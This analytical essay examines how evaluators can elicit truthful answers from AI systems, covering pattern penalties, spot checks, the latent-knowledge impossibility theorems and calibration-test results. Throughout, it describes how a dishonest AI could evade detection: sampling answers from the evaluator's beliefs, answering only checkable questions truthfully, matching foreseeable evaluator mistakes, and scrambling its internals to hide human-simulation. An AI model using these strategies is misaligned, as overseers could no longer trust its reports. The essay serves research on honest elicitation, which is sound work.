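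These figures depend on the questions being independent. If an AI reports that a motor runs hot, grinds and shakes but has a sound bearing, the other answers make "sound" very unlikely, so the lie is much easier to catch. The evaluator can therefore make single lies harder by asking several connected questions about each important fact. To lie about that fact, the AI would then have to change all the connected answers into a story the evaluator finds plausible.

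The scheme itself gives the AI no reason to lie on that question, since the lie earns the same as the truth. But even a small reward from elsewhere then determines which answer earns more. If the lift AI also earned a point for every lift that stayed in service, it would gain by reporting a worn bearing as sound.

### What spot checks add

In a spot check, the evaluator finds out the true answer to a small random share of the questions. The lift manager, for example, might have a few motors opened. This gives the evaluator some of the information that no test on the answers alone can supply. On questions where "yes" has a 70 percent chance of being true, a sampler matches the truth 58 percent of the time, so it passes 20 checks with probability $0.58^{20}$, or about 2 in 100,000. Pseudorandom answers do no better. An AI that always answers "yes", which the pattern penalties were meant to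 catch, passes about 8 times in 10,000. Where the evaluator can check any question, checks alone therefore almost always catch both policies.

Random checks are weaker when the evaluator is already nearly certain. If the evaluator is 99 percent sure of each answer, an AI that picks its answers at random according to those beliefs matches the truth 98 percent of the time and passes 20 checks about two times in three. A single lie among 1,000 answers is even harder to find, since 20 random checks catch it only 2 percent of the time. The evaluator can still make truth the better choice by setting the penalty for a failed check at more than 50 times what the AI would gain from the lie.

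All this applies only to questions that the AI thinks might be checked. The manager can open a motor, but nobody can check a camera hack that relies on physics no human understands. If the AI can tell which questions can be checked, it can answer those truthfully and then draw the remaining answers from the evaluator's distribution, given those true answers. It passes every check, and its full set of answers has penalised properties no more often than the truth does. The evaluator doesn't have to check many answers, but the AI has to think that any of them might be checked.

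### Checks that are sometimes wrong

Checks can also be noisy, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that someone lied. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study this problem using the example of a home exam. Students report their own scores between 0 and 1, and a teacher can call some of them in to retake the exam under supervision. The teacher wants to make truthful reporting each student's best strategy and to grade accurately, while calling in as few students as possible.

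If the retake reveals the true score exactly, the best rule has a simple form. The teacher picks a cutoff $\gamma$ and gives every student who reports less than $\gamma$ a grade of $\gamma$ without a check. She calls in a student who reports a higher score $r$ with probability

$$\frac{r-\gamma}{r+\xi},$$

and gives a student caught lying the lowest allowed grade, $-\xi$. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, she checks a report of 0.8 with probability 0.375. A student who falsely reports 0.8 expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is what she would have got for admitting to a low score. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule which keeps truth-telling optimal and never marks down a truthful student can beat every rule of this form. On the distribution of American SAT scores, the teacher can keep the average error under 5 percent of the grade by checking 20 percent of the students.

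The rule breaks down if a retake gives a random score that is right only on average. An honest student can have a bad day, and the teacher would punish her as a liar. Meir and colleagues therefore use a proper scoring rule, spread over the chance of being called in. In their simplest version, a student who reports $r$ retakes the exam with probability $r$. If she isn't called, her grade is $r + 1/4$, and if she is called and scores $s$, it is $2s - 3/4$. For a student whose true average is $t$, the expected grade works out to

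$$\tfrac14 + 2rt - r^2,$$

which is highest when $r = t$. The teacher never has to decide whether anyone lied.

The noisy version requires more checking. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher calls in half the students and gives grades that are 1/12 too high on average. By the formula for exact checks, a teacher with the same lowest grade and average error would need to call in only about 11 percent. (This comparison is not taken from a source.) The noisy version also needs negative grades. Meir and colleagues conjecture that without negative grades, no scheme does better than a mixture of checking everybody and giving everybody full marks.

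The same thing happens with 20 spot checks if each randomly gives the wrong result 10 percent of the time. The truthful AI then passes all 20 only 12 percent of the time, so the evaluator has to allow some mismatches. If it requires at least 15 matches, the truthful AI passes 99 percent of the time, but the sampler's chance of passing rises from 2 in 100,000 to about 7 percent.

Random errors weaken the checks without favouring any particular lie. Predictable errors are worse, because an AI that can foresee a wrong result earns more by agreeing with it.

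### Two impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this concern about predictable errors into a theorem. It describes the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for the AI's answer and its reward. The AI answers a question about a variable $Y$, and its answer is honest if it names the value the AI considers most probable. Its reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.

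An AI is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every change of circumstances in some range. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some training situation, the AI's best guess about what the evaluator will conclude differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator.

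The reward depends only on whether the AI's answer matches the evaluator's conclusion, so the best answer is the conclusion the evaluator will most probably reach. Where the evaluator's mistake is learnable, that conclusion differs from the answer most likely to be true, and a robustly capable AI gives the evaluator's probable conclusion instead. To show that the AI doesn't share the mistake, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result by two of them, Richens and Everitt, that an AI that does well in enough different circumstances must have an accurate model of the world. That result holds for almost all diagrams in which the best policy depends on circumstances and the AI's answer affects only its reward. The paper also assumes that the AI and the people who train it model the world using the same variables.

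Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer correctly labels simple code to train an AI to judge whether code is correct, but later the AI is given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, meaning that for all the developers know it may produce any of them, then it may produce the evaluation simulator.

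The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so an AI that pursues the second goal everywhere is also optimal in training, and the method may produce it. Outside training, this AI repeats the engineer's mistakes. The argument formalises the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. It shows that the bad outcome is possible but doesn't estimate its probability.

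### Whether the theorems apply to penalties on whole vectors

Theorem 5.1 does not cover the 2022 scheme. With 1,000 questions at 70 percent, the evaluator's best guess is "yes" every time, and about 300 of those guesses are wrong in ways that a well-informed AI can foresee. Under the reward that Friedl and colleagues study, a capable AI would answer "yes" a thousand times. The 2022 scheme penalizes that answer vector, so it does not follow that matching the evaluator's guesses earns the most. Even if the whole vector were treated as one answer to a single large question, the reward that Friedl and colleagues study would go only to the most likely vector, which is again a thousand yeses, whereas the 2022 scheme rewards about $2^{881}$ other vectors.

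Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply as stated either, because it assumes the same reward. But its reasoning carries over in a simpler form, though this extension doesn't come from a source. The posterior sampler earns at least as much reward as the truthful AI during training, so a method that doesn't favour any one of the AIs with top rewards may produce the sampler. This holds even if the evaluator never starts making mistakes in new circumstances. On the strict definition, the truthful AI isn't even robustly capable, since it is penalised in the rare cases where the true answers have a penalised property, while a sampler that redraws avoids the penalty. Truthful answers are a possible result only if policies that fall short of the best reward by a small fraction of a penalty also count.

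Exact spot checks bring the scheme closer to the theorem's setting. Checkable questions correspond to the training situations, where the evaluator is always right, and uncheckable questions correspond to the new circumstances. An AI that answers truthfully everywhere earns nearly the same reward as one that is truthful only on checkable questions. The pattern penalties do rule out some untruthful strategies, because on uncheckable questions the second AI has to sample its answers instead of giving the evaluator's best guess each time.

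Both arguments hold only if the training method doesn't favour truthful AIs for any reason other than their reward. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback based on an AI's internal workings, which might provide such a reason. Some entrants to the 2022 contest had tried to detect human simulators by testing whether a second model could easily use their internal activity to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could scramble its internal computation so that nobody could adapt it to any other task. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, the simulator is simpler than the translator even with the scrambling added.

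## What theorems about calibration tests say

The 2022 comment gives failing a calibration test as its example of a property to penalise. Statisticians and economists have studied such tests for decades, mostly to find out whether a forecaster knows what he claims to know, and several of their theorems show that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass. These theorems don't transfer directly to the 2022 scheme, because the roles are different. (The calculations below about the 1,000 questions, the lifts, the fines and the 300 days of weather come from no source.)

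### Who states the probabilities

In the forecasting literature, an expert states probabilities, and a tester compares them with outcomes that nature determines. In the 2022 scheme, the evaluator states the probabilities, and the AI's answers are the outcomes. Nature still determines the true answers, but the evaluator doesn't see them.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a probability distribution over all possible sequences of outcomes a theory. They require a test to have at most probability $\varepsilon$ of rejecting the correct theory. The union-bound proof gives the 2022 scheme the same basic guarantee, with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

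Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, point out that an honestly stated theory is easy to test. The tester picks an event that the theory makes very improbable and rejects the theory if the event happens. The evaluator in the 2022 scheme also looks for very improbable events, but when one happens it rejects the answers and keeps the theory. Rejecting the answers makes sense only if the theory is right, which the scheme assumes.

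Cheating is also easier in the 2022 scheme than in a calibration test. An AI that knows the evaluator's distribution can pass by drawing its answers from it. An expert who knows nothing about the weather has no such distribution to copy, so it is more surprising that she can pass a calibration test.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

In 1998 Foster and Vohra published a proof that a forecaster, even one who knows no meteorology, can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, provided she makes some of her choices at random. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and the paper was published seven years after the technical report.

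Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who chooses each day's weather and remembers all the earlier forecasts. The forecaster picks each forecast from a short list of values. The calibration score, computed at the end, is the average over all days of the distance between the day's forecast and the share of rainy days among the days with that same forecast.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. She can work out the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest value on her list. If the list is 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent, rounding adds at most 5 percentage points to her score. After 1,000 days, luck adds at most another 5 points on average, so her expected score is at most 10 points. With $N$ values on the list, $N^3$ days are enough for an expected score of at most $1/N$.

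In reality she doesn't know the strategy. But von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a finite game, if she has a good enough reply to every random strategy of the rainmaker, she also has a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. This step is valid here because the game is finite and both players can randomise. It is usually a fallacy. In Hart's example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is the mother of all children.

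The result fails without randomness. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, the rainmaker could work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50 percent. Every forecast value would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

In the 2022 scheme, the evaluator states the probabilities, so Foster and Vohra's theorem applies to the evaluator and not to the AI. If the evaluator used their method to forecast each answer after seeing the earlier ones, its forecasts would be close to calibrated for any answers the AI gave, including a thousand yeses. A calibration check therefore would not detect untruthful answers.

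Ordinary learning from the answers can have a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator initially considers every share of yeses from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After $n$ yeses in a row, it gives the next yes a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If the AI answers "yes" a thousand times, the evaluator's successive forecasts add up to about 6.5 expected noes, and it sees none, so its average error is less than one percentage point. Its original distribution gives a thousand yeses a probability of 1 in 1,001, which is far too high for a list of a million tests to penalise. The pattern penalties therefore work only if the evaluator has definite expectations that don't come from the AI's own answers.

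### Why every finite test has the same weakness

Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very large class of other tests has the same problem as calibration. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a version of the proof. The theorem covers any test that stops after a fixed number of periods and is prequential, meaning that it looks only at the forecasts the expert actually made and at what happened.

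Suppose an expert who knows the true process passes the test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever that process is. Then for any $\delta > 0$, an expert who knows nothing about the process has a random strategy that passes with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon-\delta$, whatever the process is.

The proof uses another game, in which nature chooses a process and the expert chooses a theory to maximise her probability of passing. If she knew nature's choice, she could announce it as her theory and pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Nature can also choose at random among several processes, but the resulting mixture is itself a process, so she could announce the mixture. For example, nature might toss a coin to decide between rain on 60 percent of days and rain on 80 percent. The matching theory starts with a forecast of 70 percent and moves toward whichever figure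 fits the weather so far. The expert therefore has a good reply to every strategy nature can use, and the minimax theorem implies that she has a single random strategy that works against every process.

The theorem shows that such a strategy exists but not how to compute it. Still, it undermines the obvious use of a test, which is to pay only experts who know something. Suppose the tester offers a reward worth 1 but charges a fine worth 10 for failing, and the informed expert fails 1 percent of the time. She expects to gain 0.9 from the offer, and an ignorant expert expects to gain almost as much. To deter the ignorant expert, the tester would have to raise the fine to about 100, but then the informed expert would have no reason to accept either.

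This result applies to an AI that reports a probability for each question when someone later learns the outcomes, but not to one that gives plain yes/no answers. The lift manager might ask for the probability that each bearing will fail within a year, then wait a year. If he can't assume anything about how failures arise, a finite prequential test can't both reliably pass an AI that knows the true probabilities and prove that an AI read the vibration traces.

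Proper scoring rules avoid the theorem because they don't guarantee an informed expert a good score. An expert who correctly gives a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads still has an expected squared error of 0.25 per toss. But knowledge improves the score when it helps predict the outcome. If one bearing in ten will fail, an AI that gives every bearing a 10 percent chance of failing has an expected squared error of 0.09 per bearing, while an AI that can tell which ones will fail has an error of zero. The manager can't tell from a poor score whether the AI is ignorant or the failures are unpredictable, but he can still reward better forecasts more highly.

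### Tests that an ignorant expert can fail

Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the theorem by requiring the expert to submit her whole theory at the start, not only the forecasts she makes along the way. The theory includes what she would forecast after sequences of outcomes that never happen. For 1,000 yes/no outcomes, writing it out in full takes $2^{1000}-1$ probabilities.

Pomatto and colleagues describe a simpler test that shows how an ignorant expert can fail. It works for a restricted class of theories, all of which give zero probability to each individual infinite sequence. The tester picks one sequence in advance, such as rain every day forever. For each theory, she finds the shortest opening run of rain that the theory gives a probability below 1 percent, and she rejects the theory if that run occurs. A theory of 70 percent rain each day fails if it rains on the first 13 days. Even if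 an ignorant expert chooses at random from a finite set of theories, a long enough run of rain would refute them all. The test's weakness is that almost any theory passes if the second day is dry.

Olszewski and Sandroni's test does not restrict theories in this way. It uses an infinite list of sequences, such as all those in which the rain eventually stops for good. For each $k$, the tester finds an opening stretch of the $i$-th sequence long enough that the theory gives a probability of at most $2^{-(k+i)}$ to weather that matches the stretch but departs from the sequence later. These probabilities add up to at most $2^{-k}$, as in Martin-Löf's universal test. The theory fails if the actual weather is not on the list but, for every $k$, matches one of these stretches. Since the bound holds for every $k$, the correct theory fails with probability zero.

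An expert who chooses her theory at random is defeated because the list is the same for every theory. Whatever method she uses to choose, each listed sequence has an opening stretch longer than nearly all her possible theories would require. If the weather follows the sequence for that long and then departs from it, that counts against nearly all of them. Doing this for every $k$ produces weather on which she is certain to fail.

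The sequences on which she fails form a large set in a topological sense, but that doesn't make them probable, and they may never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni cite an earlier result of theirs that applies to every test that rarely rejects the correct theory. For any finite list of processes, such as a million that the tester considers possible, an ignorant expert can choose her theory at random so that she will probably pass on nearly all the weather those processes would produce.

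Another approach is to restrict the processes that can generate the weather. In the simplest case, the tester and the expert both know that the chance of rain is the same every day and that the days are independent, but only an informed expert knows the chance. The tester asks for one number and compares it with the share of rainy days. With 1,000 days and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an informed expert passes at least 99.8 percent of the time, while an ignorant one can't guarantee much more than a one-in-ten chance of passing. The minimax argument fails here because a coin toss between a 60 percent and an 80 percent chance of rain is not a process with one fixed chance, so the expert may not announce the mixture.

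Sandroni and Shmaya study the wider class of exchangeable processes, in which the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its outcomes. Every such process is equivalent to drawing a chance of rain at random and then using it every day. This class does contain mixtures of its own members, so any finite prequential test can still be beaten. With infinitely many days, though, a tester can learn the drawn chance from the weather, and can learn from the expert's successive forecasts which distribution she claims it came from. Sandroni and Shmaya then apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test to that single draw. Their result needs both the restriction to exchangeable processes and the infinite data.

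None of these tests would help the evaluator in the 2022 scheme against a posterior sampler, because they are designed to check the expert's theory, and that scheme uses the evaluator's own theory.

### Calibration scores that pay for misreporting

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that, under existing measures of calibration, even a forecaster who knows the probabilities can often get a better score by misreporting them.

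In one of their examples, the days come in blocks of three. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day of each block, the second day is always dry, and the third is always wet. The forecaster knows this, so if she is truthful she announces 50, 0 and 100 percent. Over 300 days, she says 50 percent 100 times, and the number of wet days of those 100 days differs from 50 by about 4 on average. The score in Hart's game, usually called the expected calibration error, is therefore about 4/300, or 1.3 percentage points.

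She can reduce her calibration error to zero by misreporting. If it rains on the first day of a block, she says 50 percent again on the second, which she knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, she says 50 percent on the third, which she knows will be wet. Each block then has exactly one wet day and one dry day with a forecast of 50 percent, so those forecasts match how often it rained. But she has given a useless forecast on 100 days when she knew the weather for certain. Under a squared-error penalty, which is a proper scoring rule, this would have doubled her total penalty from 25 to 50.

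This flaw isn't limited to odd sequences. For independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a truthful forecaster's "smooth calibration error" grows like the square root of the number of events $T$, while some other strategy keeps it to a power of $\log T$. The smooth calibration error is

$$\text{smCE}(x,p) = \sup_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(x_t - p_t),$$

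where $p_t$ is the forecast and $x_t$ is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The function $f$ gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do.

The proposed remedy is the subsampled smooth calibration error. It counts each day with probability one half, computes the smooth error on the days that count, and averages over all possible selections. The forecaster can no longer reliably cancel an earlier error, because the day with the error may count while the day she uses to cancel it doesn't. In the 300-day example, this removes the advantage of strategic forecasting entirely. Without subsampling, the expected smooth error is about 4 for the truthful forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. With subsampling, each block contributes +1/2 a quarter of the time, −1/2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise under either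 strategy, so both have an expected error of about 2.8.

The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. For any distribution of outcomes, the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the lowest achievable error. Misreporting can therefore still lower the expected error, but by no more than that constant factor.

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster must submit all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes, but the usual measures still reward untruthful forecasts in this setting. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. If the forecaster reports these probabilities exactly, no two forecasts are the same, so each is compared with a single outcome and the expected calibration error is at least 1/3. If she says 50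 percent every time, the error shrinks toward zero as the number of events grows.

Their own measure splits the forecasts into two groups, those below a random threshold $q$ between 0 and 1 and the rest. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by $T^2$, and averages over $q$. The expected result is the sum of two parts. The first depends on how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities $p_t$. The second, $\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$, comes only from chance in the outcomes. The forecaster can't change the second part, however she groups her forecasts, so she does best by reporting the true probabilities, which makes the first part zero.

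*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends this work to questions with more than two possible answers. It shows that a truthful measure for yes/no events stops being truthful when applied directly to the forecaster's stated confidence in her chosen answer, and gives a corrected version.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful if it reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones in the long run. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this even for independent outcomes in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. In their introductory example, $n$ fair coin tosses are followed by $n$ events that are certain to happen. With probability $2^{-n}$, every toss comes up tails, so a truthful forecaster has given heads a 50 percent chance $n$ times and it has never come up. If she keeps saying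 50 percent during the certain events, exactly half of the events she gave a 50 percent chance happen, and she looks perfectly calibrated.

Such accidents are too rare to matter much in a long series. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure under which the ratio of the truthful forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the series gets longer. They start from an ordinary measure, ignore any error small enough to be due to chance, and add a small squared-error term.

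Another conflict arises when people act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) want a low error to guarantee that anyone who trusts the forecasts loses little compared with someone who always acts on the overall frequency. They prove that any measure with this guarantee must sometimes reward misreporting heavily if it also gives calibrated forecasts a low error. A tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect because decisions change abruptly, for example when the forecast crosses the point at which someone takes an umbrella. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, because the forecaster then can't rely on landing just on one side of such a point.

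Ignoring small errors also matters in the 2022 scheme. Suppose the evaluator expects 700 yeses in 1,000 answers and takes off a point for each yes above or below that number. A truthful AI loses 11.6 points on average by chance. An AI that knows the answers could avoid this loss by changing about a dozen of them to bring the count to exactly 700, so it would score higher by lying. If the evaluator penalizes only counts below 600 or above 800, the AI has practically nothing to gain from such changes.

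The squared penalty of Hartline and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because their proof relies on nature supplying the outcomes. In the 2022 scheme, the AI supplies the outcomes, so it can remove the part of the error that comes from chance. The expected squared distance from 700 is 210 if the AI answers truthfully and zero if it adjusts its count to exactly 700.

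## How wrong the evaluator's probabilities can be

The 2022 scheme's guarantee holds only if the true answers look like a draw from the evaluator's distribution. An evaluator that is overconfident by ten percentage points breaks this assumption, and the more questions it asks, the more the error matters. (The calculations below about bits, counts, tolerances and lifts come from no source.)

### Seventy percent that should be sixty

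Suppose the evaluator again gives "yes" a 70 percent chance on every question and treats the questions as independent, but only 60 percent of the true answers are yes. A true "no" is 4/3 times as likely at the real rate as at the evaluator's rate, which amounts to 0.415 bits of evidence against the evaluator's figure. A true "yes" is only 6/7 times as likely, which is 0.222 bits in its favour. On average, each true answer adds

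$$0.4 \times 0.415 - 0.6 \times 0.222 \approx 0.033 \text{ bits}$$

of evidence against the evaluator's distribution.

After about 200 questions, the total is 6.6 bits, so the true answers are about 100 times as probable under a probability of 60 percent as under 70 percent. If the evaluator were right, a mismatch this large would occur at most 1 percent of the time, so an evaluator that accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate would penalise truthful answers. After 1,000 questions, the total is 32.6 bits, or odds of more than six billion to one. The scheme treats this mismatch as evidence of lying because it never revises the evaluator's probabilities.

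The tests in the earlier example also often penalise truthful answers. The range of 600 to 800 yeses penalises them almost half the time, because the expected count is now at the edge of that range. The list of a million tests penalises any count of about 615 or less, and truthful answers produce such a count about five times in six.

Asking more questions makes this worse. The gap between the expected and true counts grows in proportion to the number of questions, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 questions, the true count is about 7 standard deviations from what the evaluator expects, and with 4,000 it is about 14.

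Asking fewer questions helps, but it makes the count less strict. With 100 questions and the same million tests, the evaluator still catches an AI that always answers "yes", and truthful answers fail the count less than once in 1,000 times. But the count now allows up to 93 yeses, so if 60 of the true answers are yes, an AI could falsely answer "yes" to 33 of the other 40 questions and still pass.

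### What a wider tolerance gives away

An evaluator that is unsure of its probabilities could keep the 1,000 questions and accept a wider range of counts. If it wants truthful answers to pass 99 percent of the time whether the real rate of yeses is 60, 70 or 80 percent, it must accept any count from 564 to 829. If it assumed a rate of 70 percent, it would only have to accept counts within about 37 of 700.

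If 700 of the true answers are yes, the narrow range allows about 37 false yeses and the wide range allows 129. If only 600 are yes, the wide range allows 229.

If an evaluator's probabilities are accurate, the number of false answers that a count can miss grows only with the square root of the number of questions, so the evaluator can reduce their share by asking more questions. If the evaluator allows a tolerance of ten percentage points for errors in its probabilities, that share stays at ten percent or more however many questions it asks.

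### Errors with a common cause

One mistaken background belief can make an evaluator wrong about many answers at once. The lift manager expects about 10 worn bearings in 100 motors. Suppose a supplier has sent him a bad batch and 30 are worn. If he treats the motors as independent, he ignores the shared cause of the 20 extra worn bearings and puts the chance of 30 or more at about 1 in 40 million. This is far below the 1 in 10,000 threshold for his list of a hundred tests, so he penalises an accurate report.

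He would have done better to allow for a bad batch in advance. If he had given it a 5 percent chance, with 30 percent of the bearings worn in that case, his probability of 30 or more worn bearings would have been 2.7 percent, and the accurate report would have passed. A report that all hundred are sound would still have had a probability of only about 1 in 40,000, so he would have penalised it. The allowance weakens his test only against reports of too many worn bearings, so an AI that gained from extra repairs could now invent twenty without being penalised.

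The union-bound proof extends to this case. Suppose the evaluator gives weight $w$ to a hypothesis under which the answers follow a distribution $Q$, and the truth really is a draw from $Q$. Then $P(S) \ge w\,Q(S)$ for every property $S$, so adding up over the penalised properties gives

$$Q(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{1}{w}\sum_i P(S_i) < \frac{d}{w}.$$

If $d$ is 1 percent and $w$ is 5 percent, truthful answers incur a penalty less than 20 percent of the time. Lowering $d$ to 0.05 percent reduces that to less than 1 percent. These bounds don't depend on the number of questions. An evaluator that considered the right hypothesis unlikely incurs a one-time loss of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, about 4.3 here, while one that ruled it out loses a little more with every question.

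So the evaluator's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as it gives the correct hypothesis a non-negligible weight. This gets harder as its false assumptions accumulate. If it makes three unrelated false assumptions and gives the correct alternative to each a 5 percent chance, the correct combination has a weight of only 1 in 8,000. The evaluator would have to lower $d$ to about 1 in 800,000 to keep the same guarantee, and it would then miss more lies.

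Shared causes also affect the calibration test that the 2022 commenter gave as an example. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that someone with consistent beliefs should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn each outcome before judging the next event. Without that feedback, and for events whose order doesn't matter, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. The manager who allows for a bad batch doesn't regard his bearings as independent. Poor calibration is therefore not extremely improbable on his own beliefs, and it gives him no grounds for a heavy penalty.

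Consulting several people doesn't remove an error they all share. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) warn that an experimenter who uses only a few may happen to choose mostly questions that people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. They recommend using many questions. This helps if the misconceptions are unrelated, but not if one misconception affects all the answers.

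### How well calibrated people are

The gap between 70 and 60 percent is realistic. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives it as a typical result from earlier experiments. In the same research, people were right about 75 percent of the time when they gave their answer a 90 percent chance of being correct, and about 80 percent of the time when they said they were certain.

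In one such experiment reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, forty members of the armed forces at the Defense Intelligence School answered 50 two-option questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They also stated the probability that each of their answers was right, and were substantially overconfident. British undergraduates were similarly overconfident on other questions.

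People were most overconfident when they knew least. In one set of results, the least knowledgeable people were on average 68 percent confident on the hardest questions and right only 34 percent of the time. On easy questions, people were often underconfident. Psychologists dispute how much of this contrast comes from the way experimenters choose and score the questions. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on equally difficult general knowledge questions, so specialist knowledge didn't help by itself.

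People were also overconfident about quantities. When they gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, between 20 and 50 percent of the true values fell outside.

Weather forecasters did much better. In tens of thousands of rain forecasts from across the United States in 1967 and 1968, their stated chance of rain for the next forecast period differed from the actual frequency by an average of 3 percentage points. These forecasters judged the same kind of event every day and soon learned the outcome, but an evaluator cannot practice this way on questions whose answers nobody can check.

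Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined whether people can be well calibrated on more varied questions. They analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers over three years, on 344 questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 percent confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3 percent of the time.

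The competition randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training in probability. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and trained people in teams by 0.7. Further years of experience didn't improve calibration, and people who rated themselves as more expert weren't reliably better calibrated. The forecasters were far from typical, though, because most had a postgraduate degree and they regularly saw scores based on real outcomes.

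Even they were overconfident when they claimed to be certain. Those forecasts, about 8 percent of the total, came true 84 percent of the time. The table shows how quickly errors of each size would count against truthful answers. It treats "certain" as 99 percent, because an evaluator who was 100 percent certain would consider even one exception impossible. The last two columns are not taken from any source.

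| Source | Stated probability | Actual frequency | Evidence against the truth per question | Questions until the odds reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues | 70% | 60% | 0.033 bits | about 200 |
| Koriat and colleagues | 90% | 75% | 0.133 bits | 50 |
| Koriat and colleagues | certain | 80% | 0.618 bits | 11 |
| Moore and colleagues | 95% | 90% | 0.030 bits | about 220 |
| Moore and colleagues | certain | 84% | 0.441 bits | 15 |

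At the competition's average overconfidence of 2.1 points, it would take about 4,800 questions to reach the same odds. But an evaluator that kept a separate count for each stated probability, as proposed in the 2022 scheme, would penalise the truth much sooner because of the answers it felt certain about.

### Experts on the progress of AI

More recent evidence comes from forecasts about AI, a subject on which an evaluator might well have to judge an AI's claims. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and other specialists. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed,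 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of problems.

The institute concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It adds that the problems change over time and scores on later sets may be lower. A reader pointed out that the 33 percent was five problems out of fifteen.

One low median is weak evidence of poor calibration, because half of all outcomes should fall above a good median. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and the institute had already found that specialists underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. If one mistaken belief about the pace of AI caused these errors, an evaluator who shares it and asks about a hundred benchmarks will find most of the true answers higher than expected.

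The error varies, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. An evaluator that raised all its estimates to correct for past underestimates would have made some of these forecasts worse.

Replacing the specialists with proven forecasters may not help much either. In a tournament that began in 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject specialists and forecasters with strong track records did equally well overall on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

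### Training only on questions the evaluator is sure of

The 2022 commenter suggested training only on questions where people are extremely confident of the answer. If that confidence is justified, even the simple reward for believable answers does little harm. When an evaluator is 99 percent sure and is right 99 percent of the time, truthful answers score on average only about 0.01 points less per question than the answers it believes. But if it is 99 percent sure and right only 80 percent of the time, the difference is about 0.2 points, which is more than the maximum of 1/8 of a point with a calibrated evaluator.

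Certainty is much more reliable in some subjects than in others. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a college exam in which students put all their probability on one of four answers 77 percent of the time, and 98.7 percent of those answers were correct. In a study of stock market predictions, people were certain only 40 times out of 7,896, and they were right in 12 of those cases. So the evaluator has to choose questions from subjects where its confidence has matched past outcomes.

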